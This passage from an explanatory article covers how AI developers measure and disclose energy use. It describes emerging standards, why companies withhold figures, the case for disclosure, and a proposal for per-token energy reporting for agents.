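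Signatories may measure their impact with guidelines that ITU published in 2026 and describes as the first international guidelines for AI's full environmental footprint. The Green Software Foundation also calls SCI for AI the first standard of its kind. According to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), ISO, ITU and the engineering association IEEE have been working together since 2024 to avoid duplicating work. Until these three bodies agree on common units and boundaries, a company can choose the method that suits it.

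### Why developers withhold figures

Developers withhold energy figures mainly because of competition. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training computation, citing competition and safety. Energy figures could reveal some of the same information. Someone who knew the energy per token, the type of chip and the usual batch size could estimate how many parameters the model reads for each token, and from that its running cost.

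A second reason is that, without an agreed method, companies' figures are likely to be compared unfairly. A company that counts idle machines and cooling will look worse than one that counts only its chips, and it may suffer for publishing a careful figure first. Google's figure for the same prompt is 0.24 watt-hours by the broader method and 0.10 by the narrower one.

Both concerns are reasonable, but neither justifies publishing nothing. Google has released a figure for a typical prompt without revealing the size of the model behind it, and an average over several models would reveal even less. The risk of unfair comparisons is a reason to adopt a common measurement boundary. Companies could also give regulators the sensitive details in confidence and publish only the totals.

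Researchers want disclosure because outside estimates are unreliable. Published figures for one Llama model, whose design is public, differ by a factor of 43, and for closed models outsiders also have to guess the size and hardware. Customers need comparable data to choose cleaner providers, and governments need to know how much electricity demand comes from AI to plan power supplies well. Secrecy can also hurt the companies. The estimate of 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT prompt spread for two years, partly because OpenAI hadn't published its own figure.

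For agents, the most useful disclosure would be the average energy used for a new input token, a cache read and an output token, measured across a provider's whole service. Customers already receive separate token counts for these three categories, so they could calculate the footprint of any session or search. The figures would also replace the assumption about cache reads that accounts for most of the uncertainty in Hausfather's estimate.
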